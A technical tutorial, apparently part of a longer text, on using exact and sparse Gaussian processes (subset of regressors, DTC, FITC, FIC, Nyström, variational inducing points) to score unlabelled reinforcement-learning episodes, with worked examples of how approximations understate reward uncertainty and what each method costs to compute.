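# Sparse variational and random-feature Gaussian processes for scoring many unlabelled episodes

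## Scoring unlabelled episodes with a Gaussian process, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An episode is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of the agent. Many practical problems, unlike textbook ones, don't come with a formula for the reward. Nobody has a good formula for how well a robot hand has gripped a box, for example, though almost anyone can watch the attempt and say whether the grip was firm. So an expert watches episodes and scores them, and the agent learns from the scores.

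A simulator can produce a million episodes in the time it takes an expert to score 200. A statistical model fitted to the episodes the expert has labelled can predict scores for the rest. A Gaussian process suits the job because each prediction comes with a variance, which is small for episodes that resemble labelled ones and large for episodes unlike any of them. The variance helps decide which scores to trust, which to discount and which episodes to send back to the expert. Gaussian processes have a reputation for being slow, and many papers offer faster approximations. These change the variance as well as the computing time, so it matters when they are needed.

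Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the name of this setting, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, to a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano. The name has since become rarer, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still uses the arrangement, with labelled episodes training a reward model and unlabelled ones refining the agent's behaviour. In the standard statement, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or timesteps but is judged on its performance across all of them. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if the expert had scored everything, whereas an agent that ignored the unlabelled episodes would learn very slowly. The paper first suggests training a reward predictor and applying it to the unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for lower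 confidence in estimated rewards. It proposes pole balancing as a first experiment, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, had already built such a system for robots, with a Gaussian process as the predictor. On a simulated five-link arm that had to reach a target, the learner ran some 800 attempts and asked for a few tens of ratings. (A noisy program stood in for the expert in most of the simulations. On the real robots the experts were the authors.)

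### Gaussian process regression

Describe each episode by a vector of features $x$, such as its average speed and its closest approach to the goal. Write $f(x)$ for the true reward of an episode with those features. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function $f$ as random: there is one random variable $f(x)$ for every possible $x$, and any finite selection of them has a joint Gaussian distribution. That is the whole definition, which Rasmussen and Williams set out in the chapter *Regression* of their standard textbook. To specify a particular Gaussian process one needs a mean function, which people usually set to zero after subtracting the average score, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, the function that gives the prior covariance of the reward at two inputs. The usual first choice is the squared exponential:

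$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the kernel's variance, which is the prior variance of the reward at any single input, and $\ell$ is the lengthscale, the distance over which rewards stay correlated. The prior correlation between two rewards is 0.61 when their inputs are one lengthscale apart and 0.011 when they are three lengthscales apart.

Experts are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model adds an independent Gaussian error to each score: $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every input. This error covers both the expert's inconsistency and anything about the episode that affects the score but is missing from the features.

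Suppose there are $n$ labelled episodes. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between them, $\mathbf{y}$ the vector of their scores, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each of them. Conditioning on the scores leaves a Gaussian distribution for $f(x)$, with mean and variance

$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

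This posterior, computed without approximation, is the exact Gaussian process, the standard for judging approximate methods. Its mean is a weighted sum of the scores. Its variance $v(x)$ is the prior variance $k(x,x)$ minus the reduction in uncertainty that the labels provide about $x$. We call $v(x)$ the function variance because it measures uncertainty about the reward itself. Adding $\sigma^2$ gives the predictive variance, which measures uncertainty about the next score the expert would give. The distinction matters because the predictive variance can't fall below $\sigma^2$, so it can look reasonable even when the function variance has shrunk to almost zero.

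The formula for $v(x)$ does not include the scores $\mathbf{y}$, so with the kernel and the noise fixed, the variance depends only on where the labelled episodes lie. This lets us compute how much a label would reduce the variance before asking the expert for it. The weakness is that if the expert gives wildly different scores to two nearly identical episodes, the function variance is the same as if the scores had matched.

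The scores do get in by another door, through the hyperparameters: the kernel's variance and lengthscales, and the noise variance. The common practice is to choose the values that maximise the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the observed scores after averaging over all functions $f$:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12 \mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac12 \log|K+\sigma^2 I| - \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi$$

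The first term measures fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. An experiment in *Regression* shows how much these values matter. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a process with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then refitted it with the lengthscale held at wrong values. At 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data points. At 3, the noise rose to 0.89 and the fit became a slowly varying curve that left the remaining variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than at either alternative. This is reassuring when the data span several lengthscales, but labelled episodes from a single policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) may not.

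### One behaviour feature, ten labels

Take a single behaviour feature $x$ and a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and unit lengthscale. Set the noise variance to 0.1, and let the expert score ten episodes that all have $x=0$. The matrix $K$ is then a ten-by-ten block of ones, every entry of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ equals $e^{-x^2/2}$, and the variance formula shrinks to

$$v(x) = 1 - \frac{10}{10.1}\,e^{-x^2}$$

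| $x$ | Predicted score, as a share of the average label | Function variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.636 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.982 | 1.082 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 1.100 |

The labelled region is the part of the input space within about one lengthscale of a labelled episode. Here it runs from −1 to 1. By $x=3$ the labels have practically no effect on the prediction, and the function variance has returned to its prior value of 1.

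Centring the scores first, as is usual, makes the average label zero. The predicted score is then zero at every $x$. An episode of a kind the expert has scored ten times gets the same prediction as one of a kind the expert has never seen, and only their variances differ.

More labels at $x=0$ barely reduce the function variance at $x=1$. Ten more halve the variance at $x=0$, to 0.005, but lower the variance at $x=1$ only from 0.636 to 0.634, and no number of them could lower it below 0.632. A single label at $x=1$ lowers it to 0.086.

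All ten inputs in the example coincide, so $K$ is the same for every lengthscale $\ell$. The marginal likelihood therefore doesn't depend on $\ell$, and the scores can't help us choose it. The variance at $x=1$ depends on a lengthscale chosen entirely by assumption. Real projects share this problem. Away from the labels, even the exact Gaussian process is only as good as its kernel, and an approximation adds its own errors.

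### What people do with the variance

The least demanding use of the variance is to rank the unlabelled episodes and keep the scores with the lowest variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests reward models this way, by measuring prediction error on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Only the order matters, so understating every variance by the same factor would not change which scores are kept.

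Discounting needs the size of the variance too. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider a policy trained with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from a reference policy. They imagine an adversary who may replace the model's distribution over the reward with a worse one, at a price proportional to how far it departs from the original. With the price also set at $\beta$, the worst case works out at $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. For a Gaussian this is exactly

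$$m - \frac{v}{2\beta}$$

In the ten-label example with centred scores and $\beta = 0.5$, an episode at $x=0$ gets a score of −0.01 and one at $x=3$ gets −1.00. Subtracting the uncertainty term is a choice. The same paper shows that a purely Bayesian treatment, with no adversary, gives $m + v/2\beta$, so uncertainty raises the score, which is the wrong direction for anyone worried about a policy exploiting errors in the reward model.

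Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead. Their reward is linear in known features, and their uncertainty measure is, up to a constant factor, the function standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. They choose the multiple so that, with high probability, the lowered score never exceeds the true reward and falls short of it by at most twice the penalty. If an approximation understates the function variance by a factor of 100, a penalty on the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of only 10, while a penalty on the variance shrinks by the full factor of 100. Hahami and colleagues concede that their discount is useful only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models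 that report uncertainty, accordingly ranks them on calibration as well as accuracy.

To decide which episodes to send back to the expert, Daniel and colleagues first pick an episode with a standard search rule, then query the expert only if the predictive standard deviation exceeds the noise standard deviation by a factor $\lambda$. On the five-link arm, performance held steady for $\lambda$ up to 1.3. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half and moderately reduced performance, while changing it by an order of magnitude made the robot fail to learn the task. In the ten-label example, $\lambda = 1.3$ corresponds to a function variance of 0.069, which an episode reaches only a quarter of a lengthscale from the labels. $\lambda = 1.5$ corresponds to a variance of 0.125, reached about a third of a lengthscale away.

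However, high variance alone is a poor reason to query the expert. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it has yet to learn. Both of the plausibly best routes pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the values of those two foods don't affect which route is better. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four. The paper's method picks the two candidate policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, and then the query that would reduce that variance most. For a Gaussian process, both steps have exact formulas, and the reduction can be computed before asking because it does not depend on the answer.

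Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a fixed data set in which they label single transitions. They show that the learned policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the fixed data, and the second grows with the average squared uncertainty over the states that the *optimal* policy visits. If the labels come from an early, poor policy, those states may lie well outside the labelled region. The variance then matters most where there are the fewest labels to check it against.

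### An episode as a sum of steps

A single feature vector is a blunt summary of 500 steps. The alternative is to give each step its own reward $r(x_t)$, place the Gaussian process on $r$, and treat the reward of the episode as the sum over its steps. A sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the episode's reward follows a Gaussian process as well. The covariance between two episodes $e$ and $e'$, of $T$ and $T'$ steps, is a double sum over their steps:

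$$k_{\text{sum}}(e,e') = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T'} k(x_t, x'_u)$$

The formulas for the mean and variance still hold with $k_{\text{sum}}$ in place of $k$. Lindner and colleagues prove the slightly more general result that if the expert's answer is any weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, the posterior over the reward is still a Gaussian process. Weights of one give the total reward of an episode, and weights of plus and minus one give the difference in total reward between two episodes.

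This arrangement infers rewards for single steps from scores for whole episodes, but the step rewards and episode totals are not equally certain. For example, an episode might have two steps so far apart in feature space that their rewards are uncorrelated, each with prior variance 1. One score with noise variance 0.1 reduces the variance of the total from 2 to 0.095, but each step's variance falls only to 0.52 because the score constrains the sum without showing how it is split between the steps. A policy learner that uses step rewards therefore works with much less certain estimates than the episode-level variance suggests.

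Summing rewards over steps also makes the totals of repetitive episodes more uncertain. If an agent stands still for 500 steps, it repeats one input 500 times, and the prior variance of its total reward is 250,000 times the kernel's variance. If it visits 500 mutually unrelated inputs, the prior variance is 500 times the kernel's variance. Averaging over steps removes the effect of length but not of repetition. Both methods assume that the expert's judgement adds up over time, which is doubtful when, for example, a fall in the last second spoils everything before it.

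### Where the cost falls

Suppose the expert has scored 200 episodes of 500 steps each, and a million unlabelled episodes remain to be scored. According to *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* (2019), the naive approach requires order $n^3$ computation and $n^2$ storage. Here $n$ is the number of labels, so it does not include the million unlabelled episodes. In *A Tutorial on Sparse Gaussian Processes and Variational Inference*, Leibfried, Dutordoir and colleagues (2020) rightly call both requirements infeasible for large data sets.

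With one feature vector per episode, the standard algorithm factors $K+\sigma^2 I$ once into a triangular matrix times its transpose. This takes about $n^3/3$ additions and multiplications, or 2.7 million for 200 labels. Computing each variance then requires solving one triangular system, which takes $n^2 = 40{,}000$ operations, and each mean adds a few hundred. The million variances together take $4 \times 10^{10}$ operations, or four seconds at ten billion operations a second.

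The exact method's computation grows with the cube of the number of labels, but that is no obstacle here. An approximation could even be slower and less accurate. Inducing points are a small set of inputs whose function values stand in for the whole data set, and 1,000 of them is a common choice. Solving a triangular system of that size takes a million operations per variance, 25 times as many as the exact method needs, and gives a less accurate answer. The exact method is therefore the better choice for scoring whole episodes from a short feature vector with a few hundred numerical labels.

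If the labels attach to steps, 200 episodes supply 100,000 labels, and the matrix $K$ has $10^{10}$ entries, which fill 80 GB at eight bytes each. Factoring it takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and each variance takes another $10^{10}$. *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* describes a way to split the matrix products across several graphics processors so that each holds only a small part of the matrix, and reports training on over a million points without approximation. This solves the storage problem, but the computation still takes a long time. Some projects create this problem unnecessarily by dividing each episode's score by 500 and assigning an equal share to each step. That treats 200 judgements as 100,000 independent labels, so the function variance comes out far too small. The summed kernel treats the same scores as 200 labels, which keeps the matrix at 200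 by 200.

Summed kernels add computation of their own. Comparing one unlabelled episode with one labelled episode takes $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$ kernel evaluations, so comparing it with all 200 labelled episodes takes 50 million, far more than the 40,000 operations for the variance. Scoring a million episodes takes $5 \times 10^{13}$ evaluations, or about 14 hours at a billion a second.

Approximation earns its keep here. Random Fourier features, for instance, are cosines with randomly drawn frequencies whose inner product approximates a stationary kernel, one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector of these cosines. The double sum then comes apart:

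$$\sum_t\sum_u \phi(x_t)^\top\phi(x'_u) = \Big(\sum_t \phi(x_t)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_u \phi(x'_u)\Big)$$

With random features, each episode needs only the sum of its own feature vectors. Using 1,000 features reduces the evaluations per episode from 50 million to 500,000. This cuts the 14 hours to eight minutes, plus the time for the linear algebra. Using 1,000 inducing points takes the same number of evaluations, because the episode's 500 steps are compared with the inducing points instead of with 100,000 labelled steps. Inducing points also require computing the episode's own prior variance, which takes up to 250,000 more evaluations.

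Scoring episodes one at a time also ignores correlations between their errors. If two unlabelled episodes are nearly alike, the model will overrate both or underrate both, which matters to anyone comparing policies. Lindner and colleagues generate their candidate policies by drawing whole reward functions from the posterior and training a policy on each. The direct way to draw joint rewards for a million episodes is to factor their full covariance matrix, which has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up eight terabytes, however few labels there are. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, point out that the computation for the standard procedure is cubic in the number of test inputs, even when inducing points reduce the computation needed for training.

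The last source of extra computation is feedback that isn't numeric. Many experts would rather mark an episode as a pass or a fail, or say which of two episodes is better, than give a number. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits a Gaussian process to such comparisons and picks each new pair by its expected information gain. With pass/fail or comparison answers, the noise is no longer Gaussian, so the posterior has no closed form and the exact formulas no longer apply. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by treating a comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference between two rewards. It is more common to approximate the posterior iteratively. A Laplace approximation, for example, finds the most probable function values and fits a Gaussian there, factoring an $n \times n$ matrix at every step of the search.

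Ten such steps for each of 100 trial settings of the hyperparameters make 1,000 factorings per refit. At ten billion operations a second, this takes under a second for 200 episodes with one feature vector each, but about nine hours for 10,000, and an active learner should ideally refit after every batch of answers. With summed kernels, even 200 episodes are slow to process, because each new lengthscale requires recomputing the labelled matrix, which takes about five billion kernel evaluations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps the problem small by applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer of a language model's reward head, which has about 512 parameters regardless of the number of comparisons. For Gaussian processes, Leibfried and colleagues recommend inducing points, which shrink the matrix and can handle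 non-Gaussian answers in the same optimisation.

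## Subset of regressors, DTC and FITC

Inducing points save computation when many labels carry nearly the same information. *Variational Inference in Sparse Gaussian Process Regression and Latent Variable Models* (Gal and van der Wilk, 2014) gives the example of a function that is a straight line except for a kink near the origin. A few points describe the straight stretches, and only the kink needs many. Labelled steps are often redundant in the same way. Thousands out of 100,000 may show the robot hand hovering over the box in almost the same position.

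Choose $m$ inputs as inducing points, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the vector of true rewards there. Nobody observes $\mathbf{u}$, and the inducing points can sit on labelled episodes or anywhere else. Let $K_{uu}$ be the $m \times m$ matrix of kernel values between the inducing points, $\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ the vector of kernel values between an input $x$ and each of them, and $K_{fu}$ the $n \times m$ matrix of kernel values between the labelled episodes and the inducing points, with transpose $K_{uf}$. If we knew $\mathbf{u}$, the usual formulas without noise would give the reward at $x$ a mean of $\mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf{u}$ and a variance of $k(x,x) - Q(x,x)$, where

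$$Q(x,x') = \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_u(x')$$

For each pair of labelled episodes, this gives an entry of the matrix $Q_{ff} = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}$. The value $Q(x,x)$ is the part of the prior variance at $x$ that the inducing points account for. The rest, $k(x,x)-Q(x,x)$, is the residual variance, which would remain even if we knew $\mathbf{u}$ exactly. With unit variance, unit lengthscale and a single inducing point at $x=0$, $Q(x,x)=e^{-x^2}$, which is 1 at the inducing point, 0.37 one lengthscale away and 0.0001 three lengthscales away.

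Computation is faster because $Q_{ff}$ has rank at most $m$, so a standard matrix identity reduces inverting the $n \times n$ matrix $Q_{ff}+\sigma^2 I$ to inverting an $m \times m$ matrix.

Adding $\mathbf{u}$ to the model changes nothing by itself, because averaging over it gives back the original prior. According to Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, almost all sparse methods then assume that, given $\mathbf{u}$, the rewards of labelled episodes are independent of the rewards of unlabelled ones. A label can then influence a prediction only through $\mathbf{u}$. The methods differ in how they treat the residual variance. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen describe each method as exact inference under an altered prior, so we can compare the methods by their prior covariances.

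| Method | Between labelled episodes | Between labelled and unlabelled | Between unlabelled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Subset of regressors | $Q$ | $Q$ | $Q$ |
| DTC | $Q$ | $Q$ | $k$ |
| FITC | $Q$, with $k$ on the diagonal | $Q$ | $k$ |
| Nyström | $Q$ | $k$ | $k$ |

### Subset of regressors

The subset of regressors uses $Q$ everywhere, which amounts to setting the residual variance to zero. The reward at $x$ is then a weighted sum of $m$ kernel functions, one centred on each inducing point. Its mean and function variance are

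$$m(x) = \sigma^{-2}\,\mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top \Sigma\, K_{uf}\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad v_{\text{SoR}}(x) = \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{k}_u(x)$$

$$\Sigma = \left(K_{uu} + \sigma^{-2}K_{uf}K_{fu}\right)^{-1}$$

Building $\Sigma$ takes order $nm^2$ operations. After that, each mean takes order $m$ and each variance order $m^2$. With 100,000 labelled steps and 1,000 inducing points, the setup takes about $10^{11}$ operations. At ten billion operations a second, that is ten seconds, compared with nine hours for the exact method.

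For the ten labels at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1, one inducing point at $x=0$ gives $\Sigma = 1/(1+10/0.1) = 1/101$ and a function variance of $e^{-x^2}/101$.

| $x$ | Exact function variance | Subset of regressors, function variance | Subset of regressors, predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.0036 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.00018 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0000012 | 0.100 |

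The variance decreases with distance from the labels, when it should increase. At $x=3$ it is about 800,000 times too small. Checking the accuracy of the predicted scores would not reveal this, because they are exactly right at every $x$. The problem is also hard to see in the predictive variance, which only drops from 0.110 to the noise variance.

Every use of the variance fails here. Keeping the episodes with the lowest variance would select the scores that the labels support least. The adversarial discount with $\beta = 0.5$ should lower the score at $x=3$ by 1.00, but lowers it by about a millionth, less than the 0.01 it takes off a familiar episode at $x=0$. The query rule that Daniel and colleagues used on their robot arm, with $\lambda = 1.3$, sends an episode to the expert when its function variance exceeds 0.069. No episode's variance reaches that threshold, so the rule would never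 send the new behaviour to the expert.

*Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) explains the cause using the relevance vector machine, a regression model that also adds up weighted basis functions. These are usually bumps centred on training inputs, and the model discards most of them during training. Far from every centre, all the bumps are close to zero, so the function is close to zero whatever the weights are. The model therefore has almost no prior variance there, and no data can restore it because labels can only reduce variance.

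Basis functions with a longer reach don't solve the problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also tried $\log(1+\|x-x_j\|^2)$, which grows without limit away from its centre $x_j$, and the error bars still failed to grow away from the data. To explain why, they imagine drawing function values one at a time from a model with $m$ basis functions, conditioning each draw on the values already drawn. The first $m$ values can vary considerably, but together they fix all the weights and therefore every later value. In the same way, enough labels in one region can determine the reward everywhere. The false shrinking of the function variance far from the inducing points is called variance starvation (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019, *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*).

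Adding inducing points helps only near where they are placed. A second one at $x=3$ restores the variance there, but the variance collapses again by $x=6$. We could cover the whole range in one dimension, but with ten behaviour features, a grid of six points per feature would need 60 million inducing points.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's remedy, augmentation, adds a basis function centred on the test input at prediction time. On a data set of Boston house prices with 13 input features, the relevance vector machine kept an average of 27 basis functions for about 455 training cases. Augmentation lowered the average negative log density of the test outcomes from 0.469 to 0.408 without significantly changing the squared error, so most of the gain came from better variances. An exact Gaussian process scored 0.219 and had a clearly lower squared error. This experiment probably understates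 the harm in reinforcement learning. Its test houses came from the same data set as its training houses, but a changed policy can produce episodes much further from the labelled ones, where the variance collapse is worse.

The subset of regressors is still in use. MathWorks describes it in the MATLAB documentation and warns that the variance can be unreasonably small far from the chosen points.

### DTC

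The deterministic training conditional, or DTC, keeps $Q$ for the labelled episodes but gives each unlabelled episode its exact prior variance. Seeger and colleagues proposed it in 2003 under another name. The mean is the same as for the subset of regressors, and the function variance gains the missing residual term:

$$v_{\text{DTC}}(x) = k(x,x) - Q(x,x) + \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{k}_u(x)$$

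In the example, this variance is $1 - e^{-x^2} + e^{-x^2}/101$, which equals the exact variance at every $x$. Far from all the inducing points, $Q(x,x)$ goes to zero and the variance returns to its prior value, as it should. The computational complexity does not change, so Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen see no computational reason to assume the residual is zero.

Algorithms that search for high-reward inputs rely on this term. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019) include it when they approximate the kernel with inducing points in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, and Calandriello and colleagues prove that the resulting variance is accurate when the inducing points are suitably sampled.

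The example makes DTC look more accurate than it generally is, because all ten labels are at the inducing point. DTC is exact whenever the inducing points include every distinct labelled input. Otherwise, its variance at $x$ cannot fall below the residual variance $k(x,x)-Q(x,x)$, however many labels the expert supplies at $x$.

This limit arises from an inconsistency in DTC's prior. A Gaussian process assigns one prior covariance to each pair of inputs, but under DTC the reward of an episode at $x=1$ has prior variance 1 while the episode is unlabelled and 0.37 once the expert has scored it. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen therefore conclude that DTC does not correspond exactly to any Gaussian process.

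For a fixed set of labels, this does little harm to joint predictions. The unlabelled episodes have a valid joint distribution with the exact residual covariances between them, so nearly identical episodes get strongly correlated errors. Problems arise when an unlabelled episode becomes labelled, which happens at every query in active learning.

Lindner and colleagues choose queries by computing how much each answer would reduce the variance. Suppose we do this with DTC's joint distribution for the unlabelled episodes, keeping the ten labels and the inducing point at $x=0$. The calculation predicts that one label at $x=1$ will lower the variance there from 0.636 to 0.086. But when we obtain the label and refit DTC with that episode among the labelled ones, the variance is still 0.636. The predicted reduction is also unchanged, so the algorithm may ask the expert for the same label again and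 again. Adding an inducing point at $x=1$ along with the label lowers the variance to 0.086, as predicted, and prevents the repeated queries.

Augmentation, which temporarily adds each test input to the inducing points, would also fix this. But each prediction then involves all $n$ labels and takes order $nm$ operations. With 100,000 labelled steps and 1,000 inducing points, that is 100 times the usual $m^2$. For a million unlabelled episodes, adding inducing points where the expert has given new labels takes much less computation.

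It might seem better still to keep the exact kernel between labelled and unlabelled episodes as well. This is the Nyström approximation, which Williams and Seeger proposed for Gaussian process regression in 2001. It replaces only the matrix that needs inverting:

$$v_{\text{Nys}}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (Q_{ff}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

These covariances may be inconsistent. For example, with the inducing point at $x=0$ and a single label at $x=3$, the approximate prior variance of the labelled reward is 0.0001, but its covariance with an unlabelled reward at the same input is 1. The formula then gives the unlabelled reward a variance of $1 - 1/0.1001$, or about −9. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen point out that also replacing $k$ with $Q$ in the covariance between labelled and unlabelled rewards turns the method back into DTC.

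The name Nyström has a second, harmless use. Calandriello and colleagues call the vector $K_{uu}^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{k}_u(x)$ the Nyström embedding of $x$. The inner product of two such vectors is $Q(x,x')$, so inducing points give each episode $m$ features, as random Fourier features do.

### FITC

DTC also overestimates how informative a label is about $\mathbf{u}$ when the label lies away from the inducing points. It treats each label as a measurement of the reward interpolated from $\mathbf{u}$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and ignores the error in the interpolation.

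Snelson and Ghahramani, in *Sparse Gaussian Processes using Pseudo-inputs*, correct this by adding the residual variance of each labelled input to its noise. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen named the method the fully independent training conditional, or FITC. It replaces $\sigma^2 I$ with a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ whose entries are

$$\Lambda_{ii} = \sigma^2 + k(x_i,x_i) - Q(x_i,x_i)$$

The function variance has the same form as for DTC, with a new $\Sigma$:

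$$v_{\text{FITC}}(x) = k(x,x) - Q(x,x) + \mathbf{k}_u(x)^\top \left(K_{uu}+K_{uf}\Lambda^{-1}K_{fu}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_u(x)$$

Because $\Lambda$ is diagonal, it is trivial to invert, and the setup still takes on the order of $nm^2$ operations, each mean $m$ and each variance $m^2$. With all ten labels at the inducing point, the residual variance is zero, so FITC gives the same exact values as DTC.

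To distinguish the two methods, we keep the inducing point at $x=0$ but move the labels to $x=1$. The variance at $x=0$ is then as follows.

| Labels at $x=1$ | Exact | DTC | FITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.666 | 0.214 | 0.666 |
| Ten | 0.636 | 0.026 | 0.166 |

With one label, FITC is exact, while DTC understates the variance by a factor of three. With ten labels, FITC understates it too, by a factor of nearly four. The ten episodes all have the same reward, so they share one interpolation error, which averaging their labels can't remove. FITC treats the errors as independent, so it assumes they average out. This matters for labelled steps, since neighbouring steps of one episode are usually very similar.

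A partially independent version, PITC, divides the labelled inputs into blocks and keeps the exact covariances within each block. With all ten labels in one block, it gives the exact value of 0.636 at $x=0$. Setup still takes on the order of $nm^2$ operations if no block holds more than about $m$ inputs, so the 500 steps of one episode make a convenient block when there are 1,000 inducing points. In *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025), a block-diagonal correction performs at least as well as a diagonal one with comparable computation.

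The diagonal correction also makes it possible to learn the inducing points' locations. Snelson and Ghahramani started all the points at the left end of a one-dimensional data set, held the hyperparameters at their true values and moved the points by gradient ascent on the approximate marginal likelihood. With FITC, the points spread across the data and the predictions closely matched the exact ones, but with DTC's likelihood the points soon got stuck. The noise in FITC is higher for data far from any inducing point, so moving a point slightly closer improves the fit. A small move barely improves the fit in DTC because the noise is the same everywhere.

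On a robot-arm data set with 10,000 training cases, FITC with a few hundred inducing points came close to the error of an exact Gaussian process trained on 2,000 cases. That comparison used squared error, so it is evidence about the predicted scores, not the variances. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) shows that when FITC also learns its hyperparameters, it can push the noise variance far too low. Pyro, a Python library for probabilistic models, offers both DTC and FITC but defaults to a variational method.

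### Joint predictions with FITC

FITC's variance is unambiguous for a single unlabelled episode, but Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen describe two options for several scored together. The first keeps the exact residual covariances between unlabelled episodes, as DTC does, and has the same inconsistency between labelled and unlabelled episodes. The second treats the residuals of unlabelled episodes as independent too. This version, called the fully independent conditional (FIC), is a Gaussian process whose kernel is $Q(x,x')$ between different episodes and $k(x,x)$ for an episode with itself. MathWorks' *Fully Independent Conditional Approximation for GPR Models* recommends FIC as a way to avoid the collapsing variance while keeping a valid Gaussian process.

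FIC avoids the variance collapse for single episodes, but the variance of an average can still collapse. Suppose a new policy produces 100 nearly identical episodes around $x=3$. The exact variance of their average reward is close to 1, because all 100 predictions are wrong by nearly the same amount. FIC gives each episode a variance close to 1 but almost no covariance with the others, so the variance of the average is about 0.01. Anyone comparing policies by their average predicted reward would wrongly conclude that the new policy's average is known precisely.

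The same error affects an episode's total reward when the Gaussian process predicts rewards for single steps. If an agent stands still in an unfamiliar state for 500 steps, treating the residuals as independent makes the variance of the total about 500 times too small.

Software can apply this choice without the user noticing. The source code of GPyTorch 1.9.0, a Python library for Gaussian processes, builds the inducing-point kernel from $Q$ and, at prediction time, corrects only the diagonal. The covariances between different inputs stay at their $Q$ values. Computing the variance of an average or a total correctly requires restoring the residual covariances as well. For the average of 100 episodes with one feature vector each, this takes only 10,000 kernel evaluations, or about half that by symmetry.

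## Variational inducing points and minibatch training

The subset of regressors, DTC and FITC all change the prior and then do exact inference, whereas the variational approach keeps the prior and approximates the posterior. Unlike those methods, it gives a lower bound on the exact log marginal likelihood. The gap between the bound and the exact value measures how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. Michalis Titsias introduced the method in a 2009 paper, and *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2025) restates the derivation before improving on it.

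### Titsias's bound

Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the vector of true rewards of the $n$ labelled episodes, and $\mathbf{u}$ the rewards at the $m$ inducing points, as before. The exact posterior over both is $p(\mathbf{f}|\mathbf{u},\mathbf{y})\,p(\mathbf{u}|\mathbf{y})$. Titsias approximates it by

$$q(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{u}) = p(\mathbf{f}|\mathbf{u})\,q(\mathbf{u})$$

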